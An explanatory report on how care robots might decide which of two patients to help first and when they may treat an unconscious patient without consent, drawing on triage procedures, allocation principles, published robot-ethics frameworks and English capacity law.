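# Ethical Decision Rules for Care Robots: Choosing Between Patients and Acting Without Consent

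## Care robots, the two-patient case and the ethical ideas it needs

A care robot, or carebot, helps, monitors or provides company for patients, older people or disabled people. Much of this work, such as carrying blood samples to a laboratory, is mainly a matter of navigation and raises no moral question at the moment of acting. Moral questions arise when a robot is alone with several people who need it and cannot serve them all, or when one of them cannot say what he or she wants. Machine ethics, a field that draws on computer science and moral philosophy, is the attempt to build machines that act acceptably in such situations.

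Veljko Dubljević, who works on science, technology and society at North Carolina State University, gave an example in the university's *Mathematical Formula Tackles Complex Moral Decision-Making in AI* in October 2022. A carebot is with two people who need medical help. One is unconscious and needs urgent care. The other needs help less urgently but demands that the robot treat him first. The robot must decide whom to help first, and whether to treat the unconscious patient at all when that patient cannot consent.

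Whom to treat first and whether to treat without consent are independent questions. With only one robot, order would still matter if both patients were awake and willing, and consent would still matter if the unconscious patient were alone. A designer who answers only one question can leave the other open or settle it in a way nobody intended. A robot that follows the rule "most urgent first" goes to the unconscious patient but has no instruction about whether it may touch them. A robot that takes "never treat without consent" literally has to rule out the unconscious patient, so it treats the man who is shouting.

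Urgency here means how much a patient's prospects worsen with each unit of delay. A loud demand may be a sign of pain, but it does not measure urgency. The unconscious patient's silence does not count as a refusal.

Dubljević's version leaves out most of the details an engineer would ask about, so this report makes some assumptions throughout. The robot can go to either patient, but not both at once. It can give simple first aid, such as pressing a dressing onto a wound, and it can call staff, who may be minutes away or unreachable.

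Calling staff often removes the dilemma. The robot can call while already moving, and if a nurse arrives within half a minute, its choice of bed matters little. The dilemma remains when the unconscious patient's condition worsens faster than help can come, or when nobody answers. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 systems, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) argue that a decision not to act also has a moral side. They are responding to some researchers' view that a machine should do nothing, rather than act alone, where people disagree about what is right. Their objection seems hard to escape in the two-patient case, because a robot that waits between the beds leaves the unconscious patient to get worse.

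### What care robots do in 2026

The robot in the case is much more advanced than the robots in use. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 248 publications, sorts care robots into two overlapping groups. Physically assistive robots fetch, carry and lift, while socially assistive robots talk with people or connect them to others. Neither description includes medical treatment.

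Sava belongs to the social group. It is a Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot on wheels, and a team that includes Dubljević uses it for conversation and emotional support. In *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, Respess, Blalock and Lobaton describe a pilot study in which 11 older adults and 9 family care partners met the robot. Its intended users are people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in thinking and memory beyond that of normal ageing. The participants cared most about the quality of the social interaction. Nearly all of those interviewed saw carebots as valuable companions for easing loneliness, though many worried about patronising language. The team also hopes that such robots will one day anticipate the needs of a patient who has become unresponsive, and judge when to dispense medication that a patient has not requested. These abilities are still plans,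 and the pilot only provides evidence on whether people like talking to Sava. The team writes that carebots must not replace medical professionals.

A prototype built on TIAGo, a mobile robot that can handle objects, comes somewhat closer to the two-patient case. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the robot supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home by bringing the ingredients for a simple pasta dish and reminding them of the cooking steps. If it detects the person lying on the floor, it can call emergency support, under rules that take account of whether the person assents. It has no further role in the emergency after the call. The demonstration used a simulated fall.

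In 2026, robots have spread mostly into jobs that involve carrying things or talking to people. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* describes a robot that moves empty hospital beds and others that carry specimens, medications and equipment. At the Shenzhen Nursing Home in China, robots lead tai chi, play chess with residents and fold clothes, according to Global Times' *How large is China's companion robot market?*. A Pepper robot has spent ten years on a children's ward in Padua, where it distracts children before blood tests and operations. Avvenire's *Robot umanoidi in ospedale* (2026) states explicitly that it is neither a medical device nor a therapist.

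Two hospitals that are using or testing robots still reserve some tasks for people. In Sherbrooke, Quebec, a robot called THEO takes biological samples to the laboratory. Staff still move patients and carry urgent samples that call for a fast reaction or a judgement on the spot, according to Infobae's *Un hospital de Canadá incorpora un robot autónomo para agilizar los análisis* (2026). In Milan, the Maugeri hospital is testing Alter-Ego, a humanoid robot, with patients who have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually takes away movement. Alter-Ego fetches water, guides patients through corridors and records their pain scores for the nurses. In June an operator was still steering it remotely, with an autonomous phase planned for July. The neurologist Rachele Piras said in Boursorama's *Un robot avec sourcils et mains, à la rencontre des patients* (2026) that all physical contact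 stays with human carers. She added that nobody had considered letting the robot give out tablets, because nurses check many other things while they do it. In August, Sky TG24's *Health, un robot umanoide per i pazienti con SLA* (2026) reported good acceptance among users, though acceptance does not establish clinical competence.

A robot is most likely to be the only helper present in a private home. Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026) describes Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old man with dementia in New Hampshire, whose Stretch 4 robot prompts him to eat, drink, exercise and take his medicine. The robot costs nearly $30,000, and the typical version can hold out a water bottle with a straw. His wife now leaves him alone with it while she buys groceries. The laboratory behind this trial is running pilots of about six months each with five families.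 In University of New Hampshire's *UNH’s Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing*, one of the researchers calls the project one of the few, if not the only one, to put fully autonomous robots into the homes of people with dementia.

Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, placed carebot deployment at the stage of concept studies in real settings, and cited a study of a Japanese nursing home where the robots failed to save labour and gave the staff new tasks. The home trials of 2026 have taken deployment slightly further. None of these robots treats anyone on its own judgement or has to choose between two patients in an emergency, so the two-patient case is a test for designs of machines that do not yet exist.

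### Three theories and four principles

Philosophers commonly divide theories of right action into consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. A consequentialist calls an action good if it brings about the most well-being. In the two-patient case, the robot should therefore estimate how much each patient would lose by waiting and go first to the one who would lose more. The conscious man's anger and discomfort count only as part of his loss. The estimate is the weak point, because somebody has to turn well-being into numbers and predict outcomes in time to act on them. Tolmeijer and colleagues also note that different measures of well-being can give different answers.

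A deontologist calls an action good if it follows the moral rules or duties that apply. Rules seem convenient for programmers, but they can conflict, as the duty to help people in danger does here with the duty not to treat people without their permission. The designer can rank the duties or add exceptions, but every exception makes the rule longer, and a ranking works only if someone thought of all the relevant duties beforehand.

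Virtue ethics defines the right action as the one in which a person shows good character, through virtues such as benevolence or courage. A kind and fair nurse would presumably go to the unconscious patient and be firm enough to tell the other man to wait. Machine ethicists have made little use of this theory. It is unclear whether a machine has a character, and nobody can recognise virtue in behaviour without knowing the reasons behind it.

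All three theories probably imply that the robot should go to the unconscious patient first, but their answers may differ if its first aid could do nothing for that patient. A consequentialist would then send the robot to the man it can help, while a deontologist who recognises a duty not to abandon the dying might keep it with the unconscious patient.

People seem to mix these considerations. A North Carolina State University release gives the example of a nurse who lies to a patient making obnoxious demands in order to treat someone in more urgent need first. Lying is bad, but the nurse means well and the outcome is good. The university expects most people to find the lie acceptable, though it gives no figures. The idea that people combine these considerations led Dubljević and colleagues to the Agent-Deed-Consequence formula, which scores character, action and outcome together.

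Medical ethics often relies on a few principles instead of a full theory. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made four principles standard in a 1979 textbook. Autonomy is respect for people's own choices about their lives and bodies. Beneficence means doing them good, and non-maleficence means not harming them. Justice is fairness in distributing care and its burdens. In the two-patient case, justice mostly concerns the order of help, and autonomy mostly concerns consent. The conscious man might appeal to autonomy too, but it gives him a say only over his own treatment, not over another patient's place in the queue. For the unconscious patient, beneficence is a reason to act, while non-maleficence is a reason for caution, since a clumsy machine can injure the person it is meant to help.

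The four principles are not ranked, so someone has to decide how to weigh them. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot whose designers decided in advance which principle takes priority in each situation. The robot coaches patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. If the patient is not exercising, it waits a minute and shows the next exercise, and if the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them. Both rules serve beneficence. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they are and what they would prefer, which puts autonomy ahead of beneficence. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse, to avoid harm. The paper states that severe physical problems belong in the robot's basic mission program, outside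 these ethical rules, so the rules would not cover an unconscious patient.

### From principles to a decision rule

A decision rule is a procedure that takes facts about a situation and returns a permitted, required or best action. Some systems choose the action themselves, while others only judge an action proposed by a person or another program. For the two patients, the inputs might be whether each one responds and breathes normally, how fast each is likely to get worse, what each has said, and how far away the staff are. The output might be "call staff, go to the unconscious patient, press on the wound". The robot gets these facts only from its sensors and records, so an error in either feeds directly into the decision.

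Meng, Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *From Companion to Guardian*, built a small rule of this kind into a robot dog for older people who live alone. Its inputs are four signs, each either present (1) or absent (0): a fall (F), prolonged lying (L), prolonged eye closure (E) and distressed speech (V). The program adds them up with fixed weights and caps the total at 1:

R = min(1, 0.55F + 0.35L + 0.25E + 0.50V)

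A score of at least 0.50 makes the robot stop, ask "Are you okay?" and wait 60 seconds for an answer. From 0.70 the wait is 40 seconds, and from 0.90 it is 20. A fall followed by closed eyes, for example, scores 0.80. Lying down or closed eyes alone also starts a 60-second check, although neither reaches 0.50. New signs can shorten the wait but never lengthen it. If no reassurance comes, the robot sounds an alarm and sends alerts. The rule behaved as designed in 105 automated trials and in 25 trials staged by one researcher. These results are evidence that the program follows its own rule, but little evidence of how it would perform in real emergencies.

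The rule is sensible for one person at home, which is all it was designed for, but with two patients it can put the one who calls out first. The conscious man says "help", which triggers the alarm at once. If the camera missed the unconscious patient's fall, the robot detects only that the patient is lying down with closed eyes. That scores 0.60, and the robot waits a full minute, because a sleeping person looks the same.

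Meng and colleagues chose the weights themselves to produce the pattern of responses they wanted. This is top-down design, in which people decide what matters and write it into the machine. The machine's behaviour is then predictable, and a critic can point to the number 0.55 and dispute it. But human moral knowledge is seldom precise enough to program, so some of it can be lost in translation into code. In bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples. A developer might collect several hundred cases of two patients, ask experienced nurses whom they would help first, and train a program to reproduce their answers, without anyone having to state the principle behind them. But the examples need consistent labels, and the program may learn the wrong pattern or fail on a case unlike any it has seen. If most of the patients who shouted in the training cases were also the sicker ones, the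 program could learn to treat shouting as a sign of urgency. Hybrid designs combine the two approaches, for instance by fixing a list of duties by hand and learning from judged cases how to balance them.

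## Deciding whom to help first

Ambulance crews and emergency nurses use written procedures to decide which patients to treat first, and a designer of care robots would probably start from these. Field triage is for disasters, where a few rescuers face many casualties at once. Emergency-department triage is for patients who arrive one at a time and join a queue. A robot alone with two patients is in neither situation, but both kinds of procedure set out in detail what counts as a sign of urgency.

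### Field triage with SALT

SALT stands for sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, and treatment or transport. A US committee built it from parts of existing triage systems and published it in *Mass Casualty Triage* (2008). Sacramento County Emergency Medical Services' *SALT* (2024) is a two-page version for ambulance crews and took effect in May 2026.

The rescuer begins by sorting the crowd by voice, telling anyone who can walk to go to a particular spot. The rescuer then calls out again, and a training presentation by TACDA (2020), a US civil-defence association, words this second call as "If you need help, wave your arm or move your leg". The rescuer first assesses people who lie still or have an obvious threat to life, such as heavy bleeding, then others who wave or move on purpose, and finally those who could walk.

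Rescuers therefore go first to the people who don't signal, even if others signal that they need help. The committee reasoned that a person who can follow a command has enough blood reaching the brain, and that this order will probably get rescuers to those in need of lifesaving treatment soonest. It made an exception for heavy bleeding because someone can wave and still bleed to death while waiting. It also accepted that people with impaired hearing, very young children and people with mental disabilities would sometimes come first by mistake, since there would probably not be many of them. There might be many in a care home, where many residents hear badly, have dementia or are asleep, and a robot that copied the wave call would make many unnecessary first visits. With only two patients, though, an unnecessary visit usually causes little more than a short delay.

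On reaching a casualty, the rescuer first gives whatever quick treatment could save a life, such as stopping major bleeding, opening the airway or injecting an antidote. Someone who still does not breathe once the airway is open goes into the category Dead. For everyone else the rescuer answers four questions:

- Does the person obey commands or move on purpose?
- Does the person have a peripheral pulse, for instance at the wrist?
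- Is the person free of respiratory distress?
- Is any major bleeding under control?

If all four answers are yes, the person is Minimal if the injuries are minor and Delayed otherwise. If any answer is no, the category depends on whether the person is likely to survive given the available resources. Those likely to survive are Immediate, and the rest are Expectant, which means they receive resuscitation or comfort care once there are enough resources for it.

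The unconscious patient fails the first question and is therefore Immediate, unless the rescuer thinks survival unlikely. The man who is shouting presumably passes all four, so he is Delayed or Minimal. His shouted demand shows that he is conscious and breathing, which is a reason to let him wait.

The evidence behind field triage is thin. The SALT committee found no validated system, partly because clinical studies of disasters are nearly impossible to run. Most of its figures concern START, an older procedure that uses walking, breathing, circulation and the ability to obey commands, according to CHEMM's *START Adult Triage Algorithm*. After a train crash in 2002, researchers compared the START categories of 132 patients with their eventual outcomes. Rescuers had placed 48% correctly, 49% in too urgent a category and 2% in one that was not urgent enough. START looked better in an analysis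 of 1,144 trauma patients, identifying 85% of the critically injured. The best predictors of critical injury in that group were blood pressure and whether the patient could obey commands. A robot could test the second by asking patients to raise a hand, although detecting the response would introduce further errors.

### The Emergency Severity Index

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) sorts patients into five levels, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. About 94% of US emergency departments use it, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). A nurse assigns the level by working through up to four decision points, labelled A to D, and needs only the first one or two for very ill patients.

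At point A the nurse assigns level 1 to any patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention. This includes unresponsive patients, whom the handbook defines as those who are newly unable to speak and follow commands, or who react only to a painful stimulus. At point B the nurse assigns level 2 to patients who may soon deteriorate, are newly confused or drowsy, or are in severe pain or distress. At point C the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource a stable patient will use, such as laboratory tests, imaging or intravenous fluids. Two or more mean level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. At point D the nurse checks the vital signs. In an adult, a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92% is a reason to reconsider the level.

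A demand could matter only at point B, where the nurse takes the patient's own report of severe pain but has to corroborate it by observation. If a patient with an injured limb rates the pain at 10 out of 10, the nurse should accept the rating and treat the pain with ice or a painkiller, but the patient can wait as long as the nerves and blood vessels are intact.

The shouting still matters under the handbook, however. It lists outbursts at triage among the signs of severe psychological distress, and belligerence among the signs of an altered mental state, which can come from a lack of oxygen or low blood sugar. Either severe distress or an altered mental state could put the conscious man at level 2. The Emergency Nurses Association also warns that stigma distorts nurses' judgement of patients whom others describe as "difficult". A robot that filtered out angry voices as noise would make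 the same mistake in every decision. In the two-patient case, the conscious man would still come second, since level 1 comes before level 2.

Nurses find the scale hard to apply. The handbook cites studies in which they assigned the right level 59% of the time, and one in which accuracy at point B was about 43%. The question "Is this a high-risk situation?" is a single box in the flowchart, but the handbook spends most of a chapter on it. The scale is meant for experienced emergency nurses, and copying the flowchart does not give a program their experience.

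### What an ordering can stand for

Both procedures rely on an undefended moral position about who should go first. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, set out the possible positions as eight simple principles in four categories: treating people equally, favouring the worst-off, maximising total benefits, and promoting and rewarding social usefulness. They concluded that no single principle captures everything that matters morally. They were writing about very scarce goods, such as organs and vaccines, which some patients will never get. The robot's choice is less drastic, since both patients will get its help and it decides only who gets it first.

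Five principles could be used to decide which of the two patients the robot helps first. *Most lives saved* means choosing the order with the higher expected number of survivors. *Greatest benefit* means choosing the order with the larger total gain for the patients, which may include years of life as well as survival. *Worst-off first* means helping whoever is in worse condition now, even if the robot can do little for them. *First come, first served* means helping whoever arrived or asked first, and a *lottery* gives each patient an equal chance of being helped first.

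A table in *Allocating scarce medical resources during armed conflict* lists strengths and weaknesses of several of these rules. Lotteries and queues need little information about the people involved, which would suit a robot with poor sensors. Lotteries are also hard to corrupt. Queues favour the wealthy, powerful and well connected, and a robot that used one would favour the patient who can speak. Treating the sickest first appeals to the "rule of rescue", the strong sense that we must save an identifiable person in danger. It makes most sense when a shortage is temporary, as the robot's is, because it lasts only until the first patient has had treatment.

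### The case in numbers

Suppose the unconscious patient survives with probability 0.80 if the robot treats them first and 0.50 if it treats them second. For the conscious man the figures might be 0.99 and 0.98. All of these numbers are illustrative. The expected number of survivors is then

unconscious patient first: 0.80 + 0.98 = 1.78

conscious man first: 0.50 + 0.99 = 1.49

Over a hundred such emergencies, the first order saves 29 more people. Comparing urgency gives the same answer more quickly. Waiting for the length of one treatment lowers the unconscious patient's chance of survival by 0.30 and the man's by 0.01.

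Worst-off first gives the same order. So does greatest benefit, even if it counts years of life, unless the man has more than 30 times as many years left as the unconscious patient. Only the principles that ignore medical condition can give a different order. A lottery sends the robot to the wrong bed half the time. First come, first served depends on what counts as coming first, and if it means asking first, the unconscious patient can never be first.

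In a variant of this case, the unconscious patient's chance of survival is 0.05 if treated first and 0.04 if treated second. The man has an internal injury, and his chance is 0.95 if treated first and 0.85 if treated second. Treating the unconscious patient first gives 0.05 + 0.85 = 0.90 expected survivors, and treating the man first gives 0.04 + 0.95 = 0.99.

| Principle | Losses from waiting: 0.30 and 0.01 | Losses from waiting: 0.01 and 0.10 |
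|---|---|---|
| Most lives saved | Unconscious patient | Conscious man |
| Greatest benefit, in years of life | Unconscious patient, unless the man has over 30 times as many years ahead | Conscious man, unless the other patient has over 10 times as many years ahead |
| Worst-off first | Unconscious patient | Unconscious patient |
| First come, first served | Whoever came or asked first | Whoever came or asked first |
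| Lottery | Either, with equal chance | Either, with equal chance |

In the second column, the worst-off-first and greatest-benefit rules lead the robot to different patients. Over a hundred emergencies, a robot that always goes to the worst-off saves one more unconscious patient than one that follows greatest benefit, but loses ten more conscious patients. This differs from the two-patient case because the conscious man is now the more urgent of the two, but the situations look the same from the doorway, with one patient lying still and another shouting.

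SALT and the ESI also differ here. A SALT rescuer who thinks a 5% chance is too low puts the unconscious patient in the Expectant category and moves on. Under the ESI, an unresponsive patient is level 1 whatever the prognosis. The procedures differ because they were made for different settings. The SALT committee wrote that in a mass casualty incident the aim shifts from the best outcome for each patient to the best outcome for the greatest number. A designer who adopts either procedure also adopts its aim, perhaps without noticing.

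If the numbers were reliable, losing ten people to save one would be hard to defend. But a robot cannot tell from the doorway that a patient's chance is 0.05. Suppose there is a probability p that it has misjudged the unconscious patient, whose chance would really fall from 0.40 to 0.20 with waiting. The expected loss from making that patient wait is then 0.01(1 − p) + 0.20p, which exceeds the man's 0.10 when p is above about 0.47. With these figures, moderate doubt is not enough to justify helping the worst-off first, because the robot would have to think its estimate nearly as likely to be wrong as right. But a robot that cannot tell a hopeless patient from a treatable one could easily have that much doubt.

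Few people seem to hold only one principle. In *Principles of justice in health care rationing*, Cookson and Dolan compared principles of need, maximisation and equality on a choice between four patients. Members of the public who discussed that choice in small groups seemed to support a combination of all three. Persad and colleagues also recommend a combination, the "complete lives system", which gives priority to younger people who have not yet lived a full life and includes prognosis, the number of lives saved, a lottery and instrumental value. A robot using this system would need to know patients' ages and act on them, which a care home for older people may not want from a machine. A more modest combination would be to choose the option with the most expected survivors, help the worst-off first when the difference is small, and draw lots if that does not settle the choice.

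### Travel, batteries and overstated need

Unlike a nurse at a triage desk, a robot has to consider its travel time and battery charge as well as the patients' conditions. It may also be in the middle of another task when the emergency starts.

The calculation can include small delays. If the unconscious patient's 0.30 falls evenly to zero over ten minutes, the patient loses 0.03 each minute. If the robot is already at the man's bed and needs 20 seconds to give him what he wants, the unconscious patient loses 0.01 while it finishes. The man would lose the same amount by waiting, so in terms of survival it makes no difference whether the robot finishes. But allowing such delays is easy to abuse, because thirty in a row would use up the whole ten minutes.

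*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) includes several of these factors in an early model. In the model, a hospital robot looks after up to three patients in separate rooms. It uses one unit of energy for each unit of distance it travels along the hallways, and once it starts recharging, it cannot stop until the battery is full. Patients send requests for anything from a glass of water to resuscitation, and the robot can either answer the request or recharge.

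The designers don't let patients tell the robot how urgent a request is, because patients would be tempted to call everything urgent. The robot therefore knows only how likely each kind of task is. It could choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In the paper's counterexample, the robot is with a patient who needs resuscitation, and it has enough power to help but not to return to the charger afterwards. It is fairly certain that other patients will need resuscitation later. For some values and probabilities, leaving has the highest expected utility. Baum and colleagues think the robot should stay and help, and they add that even those who disagree should worry about the effect on trust if people saw a robot walk out.

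Their remedy is a filter that the robot applies before it considers any utilities. If the task has high priority, the robot must answer. If the task has low priority and answering it would leave the robot unable to reach the charger, the robot must recharge. Otherwise it may do either. This hard constraint gives the guarantee they want, but the robot cannot apply it without knowing the task's priority, which the design conceals.

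The final version of the rule therefore returns from a filter to a sum. Each possible case has a weight, which is its probability times the relevance of the principle that applies to it. The robot scores each option by adding the option's expected utility to the weights of the cases that support it. Suppose a request has a 2% chance of being for resuscitation, under a principle with relevance 20, and a 98% chance of being for water, which the robot lacks the battery charge to bring, under a principle with relevance 1. The weight for answering is 0.02 × 20 = 0.40, and the weight for recharging is 0.98. If the expected utilities are equal, the robot recharges, and one time in fifty it leaves someone to die. Baum and colleagues admit that nobody could verify that such a robot will always attempt a rescue. They would demand stricter guarantees for autonomous weapons and trading systems, and it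 is not obvious why the guarantees for resuscitation should be weaker.

The model is a worked example, without an experiment. Its weakness in the two-patient case is that it starts only when it receives a request, so an unconscious patient would have to rely on a monitor or a passer-by to send one.

The best available figures on how much harm overstating can do come from traffic. Frasheri, Struhar and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making*, simulated five cars passing a junction, with 800 runs for each scenario. A car with priority, such as an ambulance, could turn the light green, and one car could falsely claim priority. On average, the car making the false claim arrived sooner and all the others arrived later, including the real priority car.

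The paper's main contribution is CAESAR, a framework for robots that take requests from several people and machines. A CAESAR robot checks each request in three layers. The first is its ethical rules, which would lead a care-home robot to reject an order for a harmful dose of medicine. If the order is for a larger but permissible dose, the robot checks at the second layer whether the sender has the authority to change prescriptions. The third layer is trust, based on the sender's role and past behaviour. The framework does not cover which patient should have priority during a shortage. Frasheri and colleagues call that an open problem.

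A trust score might discourage false claims among cars, but it could be dangerous with patients, because someone with dementia who calls for help twenty times a day may have a real emergency on the twenty-first call. It is safer for the robot to observe the patient's condition than to rely on the patient's record of past calls, just as nurses check a pain score against what they observe at the bedside.

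### Letting users' values decide

All the methods so far fix the ordering in advance. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) instead bases it on the users' preferences. In the paper's scenario, a robot is already serving one person when another asks for something else. The robot negotiates with itself, arguing for each user in turn. Laws and regulations come first, and the users' preferences decide only what these leave open.

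Each user registers an ethical profile through an app, which ranks from 1 to 5 how strongly they want the robot to prioritise particular groups. Each user also has a status, a list of true-or-false conditions such as being elderly or being in a hurry. In the published example, the robot is in a shopping centre guiding Alice, who has a small child with her and urgently needs a toilet, when Bob, who is elderly, asks the way to the pharmacy. Their ranks are as follows.

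| Give precedence to | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| Disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| People in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| People with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| People with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

An offer consists of a user's goal and some of that user's true conditions. Its impact is the sum of the ranks that the receiver's profile gives those conditions. The receiver compares this sum with the impact of their own complete offer, calculated using the same profile. If the other person's offer scores higher, the receiver accepts it and gives way. Otherwise, the receiver rejects it and makes a counter-offer. Each new offer from the same user reveals one more condition. A receiver with nothing left to reveal quits, and the robot falls back on a built-in rule, such as first come, first served. An emergency covered by law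 can override the negotiation at any point.

The interrupting user starts, so Bob offers "elderly". Alice ranks elderly people at 2, while her own complete offer scores 7 (4 for the child and 3 for urgency), so she rejects his offer and offers "with a small child". Bob gives that a 5, against 4 for his own complete offer, so he accepts and the robot carries on with Alice. Each of them has in effect decided by their own values that she should go first, which is an attractive feature that a fixed ranking lacks.

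On a literal reading, the stopping rule has the odd consequence that the order in which Alice reveals her conditions can decide who gets the robot. Suppose the robot is serving Bob when Alice interrupts, and she reveals her urgency before she mentions the child. Bob compares 3 with 4 and declines. He has no second condition to reveal, so he quits and keeps the robot under first come, first served. If Alice had mentioned the child first, he would have given way.

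That effect did not appear in the simulations. Reichert and colleagues invented ten users, worked out by hand who should win for each of the 45 pairs in both roles, and ran all 90 cases with a simulated TIAGo robot. Every result matched, and swapping the roles never changed the winner. Decisions took about 1.0 to 1.6 seconds, including roughly a second of start-up time, even with 100 ranked groups per profile. Because the expected answers came from the same profiles, the 90 matches show that the program works as intended, not that patients or nurses would approve of the results. Reichert and colleagues name studies with real users as a next step. They also assume that users are mostly honest, though some emergencies need outside proof, such as a boarding pass for someone about to miss a flight.

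An unconscious patient cannot fill in a profile, but they may have registered one earlier, or the robot could use a default and detect some of their conditions with its sensors. The larger problem is that the robot can still choose the other patient, as an example with the published ranks shows. Suppose the conscious man has Alice's ranks and is elderly and disabled with a health condition. By his own ranks, his complete offer scores 2 + 2 + 5 = 9, while the unconscious patient's urgency and health condition score 3 + 5 = 8, so he never gives way. If the unconscious patient has a default profile that ranks every condition 3, their own offer scores 6 and the man's first two conditions also score 6, and a tie is not enough to win. The unconscious patient's side has nothing more to reveal and quits, so the robot turns to first come, first served and stays with the man who is shouting.

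The method fails here because it doesn't account for how severe a condition is. A sore knee and a stopped heart both count as "health conditions", so two mild conditions can outweigh one that is about to kill somebody. In practice the emergency override should catch this case, but then a fixed rule makes the decision and the negotiation contributes nothing. Self-negotiation is better suited to conflicts in which nobody is in danger, such as which of two residents the robot should walk to lunch first.

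### When a robot should refuse a demand

Once the robot has decided whom to help first, it still has to deal with the man who objects to that decision. Guide-dog trainers teach their dogs to disobey commands that would lead the owner into danger. Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) propose a similar approach for care robots, in five steps, in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*. The robot keeps some constant objectives, such as people's safety. It works out what the user currently wants, then how the user expects to get it. It checks whether that plan conflicts with the constant objectives. If it does, the robot mediates, which can mean anything from suggesting an alternative to ignoring the instruction.

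Paster and colleagues give the example of Mohammed, a care-home resident with respiratory problems and depression, who asks the robot to help him relax and wants a bag from another room. The robot offers chewing gum. When he insists on the bag, the robot concludes that he wants the cigarettes that may be in it, refuses, and suggests meditation or a talk with a nurse. No one has tested the design on residents, and Paster and colleagues point out several faults: the bag might only contain a phone, Mohammed may prefer smoking to being healthy, and the framework has no explicit guidance for several users whose aims conflict, which is the situation with two patients.

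The steps can be stretched to cover this case. The constant objective is the safety of both patients, the man wants treatment now, and he expects to get it by insisting. Obeying him would leave the other patient 0.30 worse off in the first set of numbers, so the robot should refuse. This is easier to justify than refusing Mohammed, because the conscious man keeps his say over his own treatment and only has to wait for it, while the robot overrides Mohammed's choice about his own lungs for his own good (the home's ban on smoking is a separate reason).

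The robot should still listen to him when it refuses to help him first. If he mentions chest pain, which may be a level 2 complaint under the ESI, the robot should re-estimate how much he would lose by waiting. It can tell him that it has called staff and will come to him next, without disclosing the other patient's condition. It might also ask him to help. Under TACDA's presentation, rescuers may have lightly injured people hold pressure on a wound or keep an airway open under close supervision, and a man strong enough to shout may be strong enough to do that.

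## Acting for a patient who cannot consent

After the robot has been sent to the unconscious patient first, it still has to be determined what it may do on arrival. Suppose the patient is bleeding from the arm and the robot is holding a dressing. Touching someone without consent can be a civil wrong or a crime, even when the motive is kind, though the same touch is normally lawful if the patient consents. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs decisions for people who cannot make their own, and its official notes mention battery and assault among the claims and charges a carer might face.

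### What makes consent valid

Consent counts only if the person knows what they are agreeing to, is free from coercion and has capacity, which is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, people are unable to make a decision if they fail at one or more of four tasks:

- understanding the information relevant to the decision
- retaining that information
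- using or weighing it in making the decision
- communicating the decision by any means

The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of agreeing, refusing or not deciding. To decide about the dressing, the patient should understand that the arm is bleeding, that the robot would press on it, and that the bleeding may continue if nobody does. The inability to decide must come from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which can be temporary, such as a concussion.

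Some of these tasks are easier than they sound. A person has to retain the information only for a short time, so a resident with a poor memory can consent to a dressing even if she forgets about it by dinner. An explanation in simple words or pictures is enough if she can follow it. A paralysed patient who can only blink for yes and no can still communicate a decision, but a robot that listened only for speech would wrongly classify him as lacking capacity.

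The law varies between US states, but clinicians commonly assess four similar abilities: understanding the information, appreciating that it applies to oneself, reasoning about the options and expressing a choice. The English test does not list appreciation separately. A patient might agree that an untreated wound can be fatal but insist that the blood on her sleeve is someone else's. An American assessor would probably find that she lacks appreciation, and an English one that she cannot use the information.

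The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also limits how anyone may apply the test. A carer must assume that a person has capacity unless there is proof otherwise, and must take all practicable steps to help the person decide before concluding that they cannot. An unwise decision is not proof of incapacity, and neither is a person's age, appearance or diagnosis. This rules out the simplest design, in which the robot reads "dementia" in the patient's record and stops asking. A woman with dementia may be able to decide about a plaster but not about an operation, and she may be unable to decide about either for an hour when her blood sugar drops. The robot therefore has to ask about each decision separately and discard an old answer when her condition changes.

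The same presumption applies to the conscious man in the two-patient case. His demand shows that he wants treatment, though the robot should still tell him what it is about to do. A carer must respect a capable patient's refusal, but the man's demand does not give him a right to the treatment. *Advance Decisions* (Ruck Keene, 2026) quotes the Act's official code of practice, which states that nobody has a legal right to demand specific treatment.

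### Treating without consent in an emergency

Many legal systems have an emergency exception that lets a carer treat a patient without consent if the patient cannot decide, delay would endanger the patient's life or health, nobody with authority to decide is available in time, and the carer knows of no valid refusal. The exception covers only the treatment needed to avert that danger. Lawyers sometimes explain it as implied consent, although an unconscious patient has done nothing to indicate consent.

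In England and Wales, a more general rule covers most of these cases. Under section 5 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person who gives care or treatment is in the same legal position as if the patient had consented, provided they first take reasonable steps to find out whether the patient lacks capacity, and reasonably believe both that the patient does and that the act is in the patient's best interests. The rule covers routine washing as well as emergency treatment for a haemorrhage, but urgency presumably changes which steps are reasonable. A robot beside a bleeding patient has only seconds to act, so it doesn't have time to telephone the patient's daughter, as a nurse with an hour to spare could.

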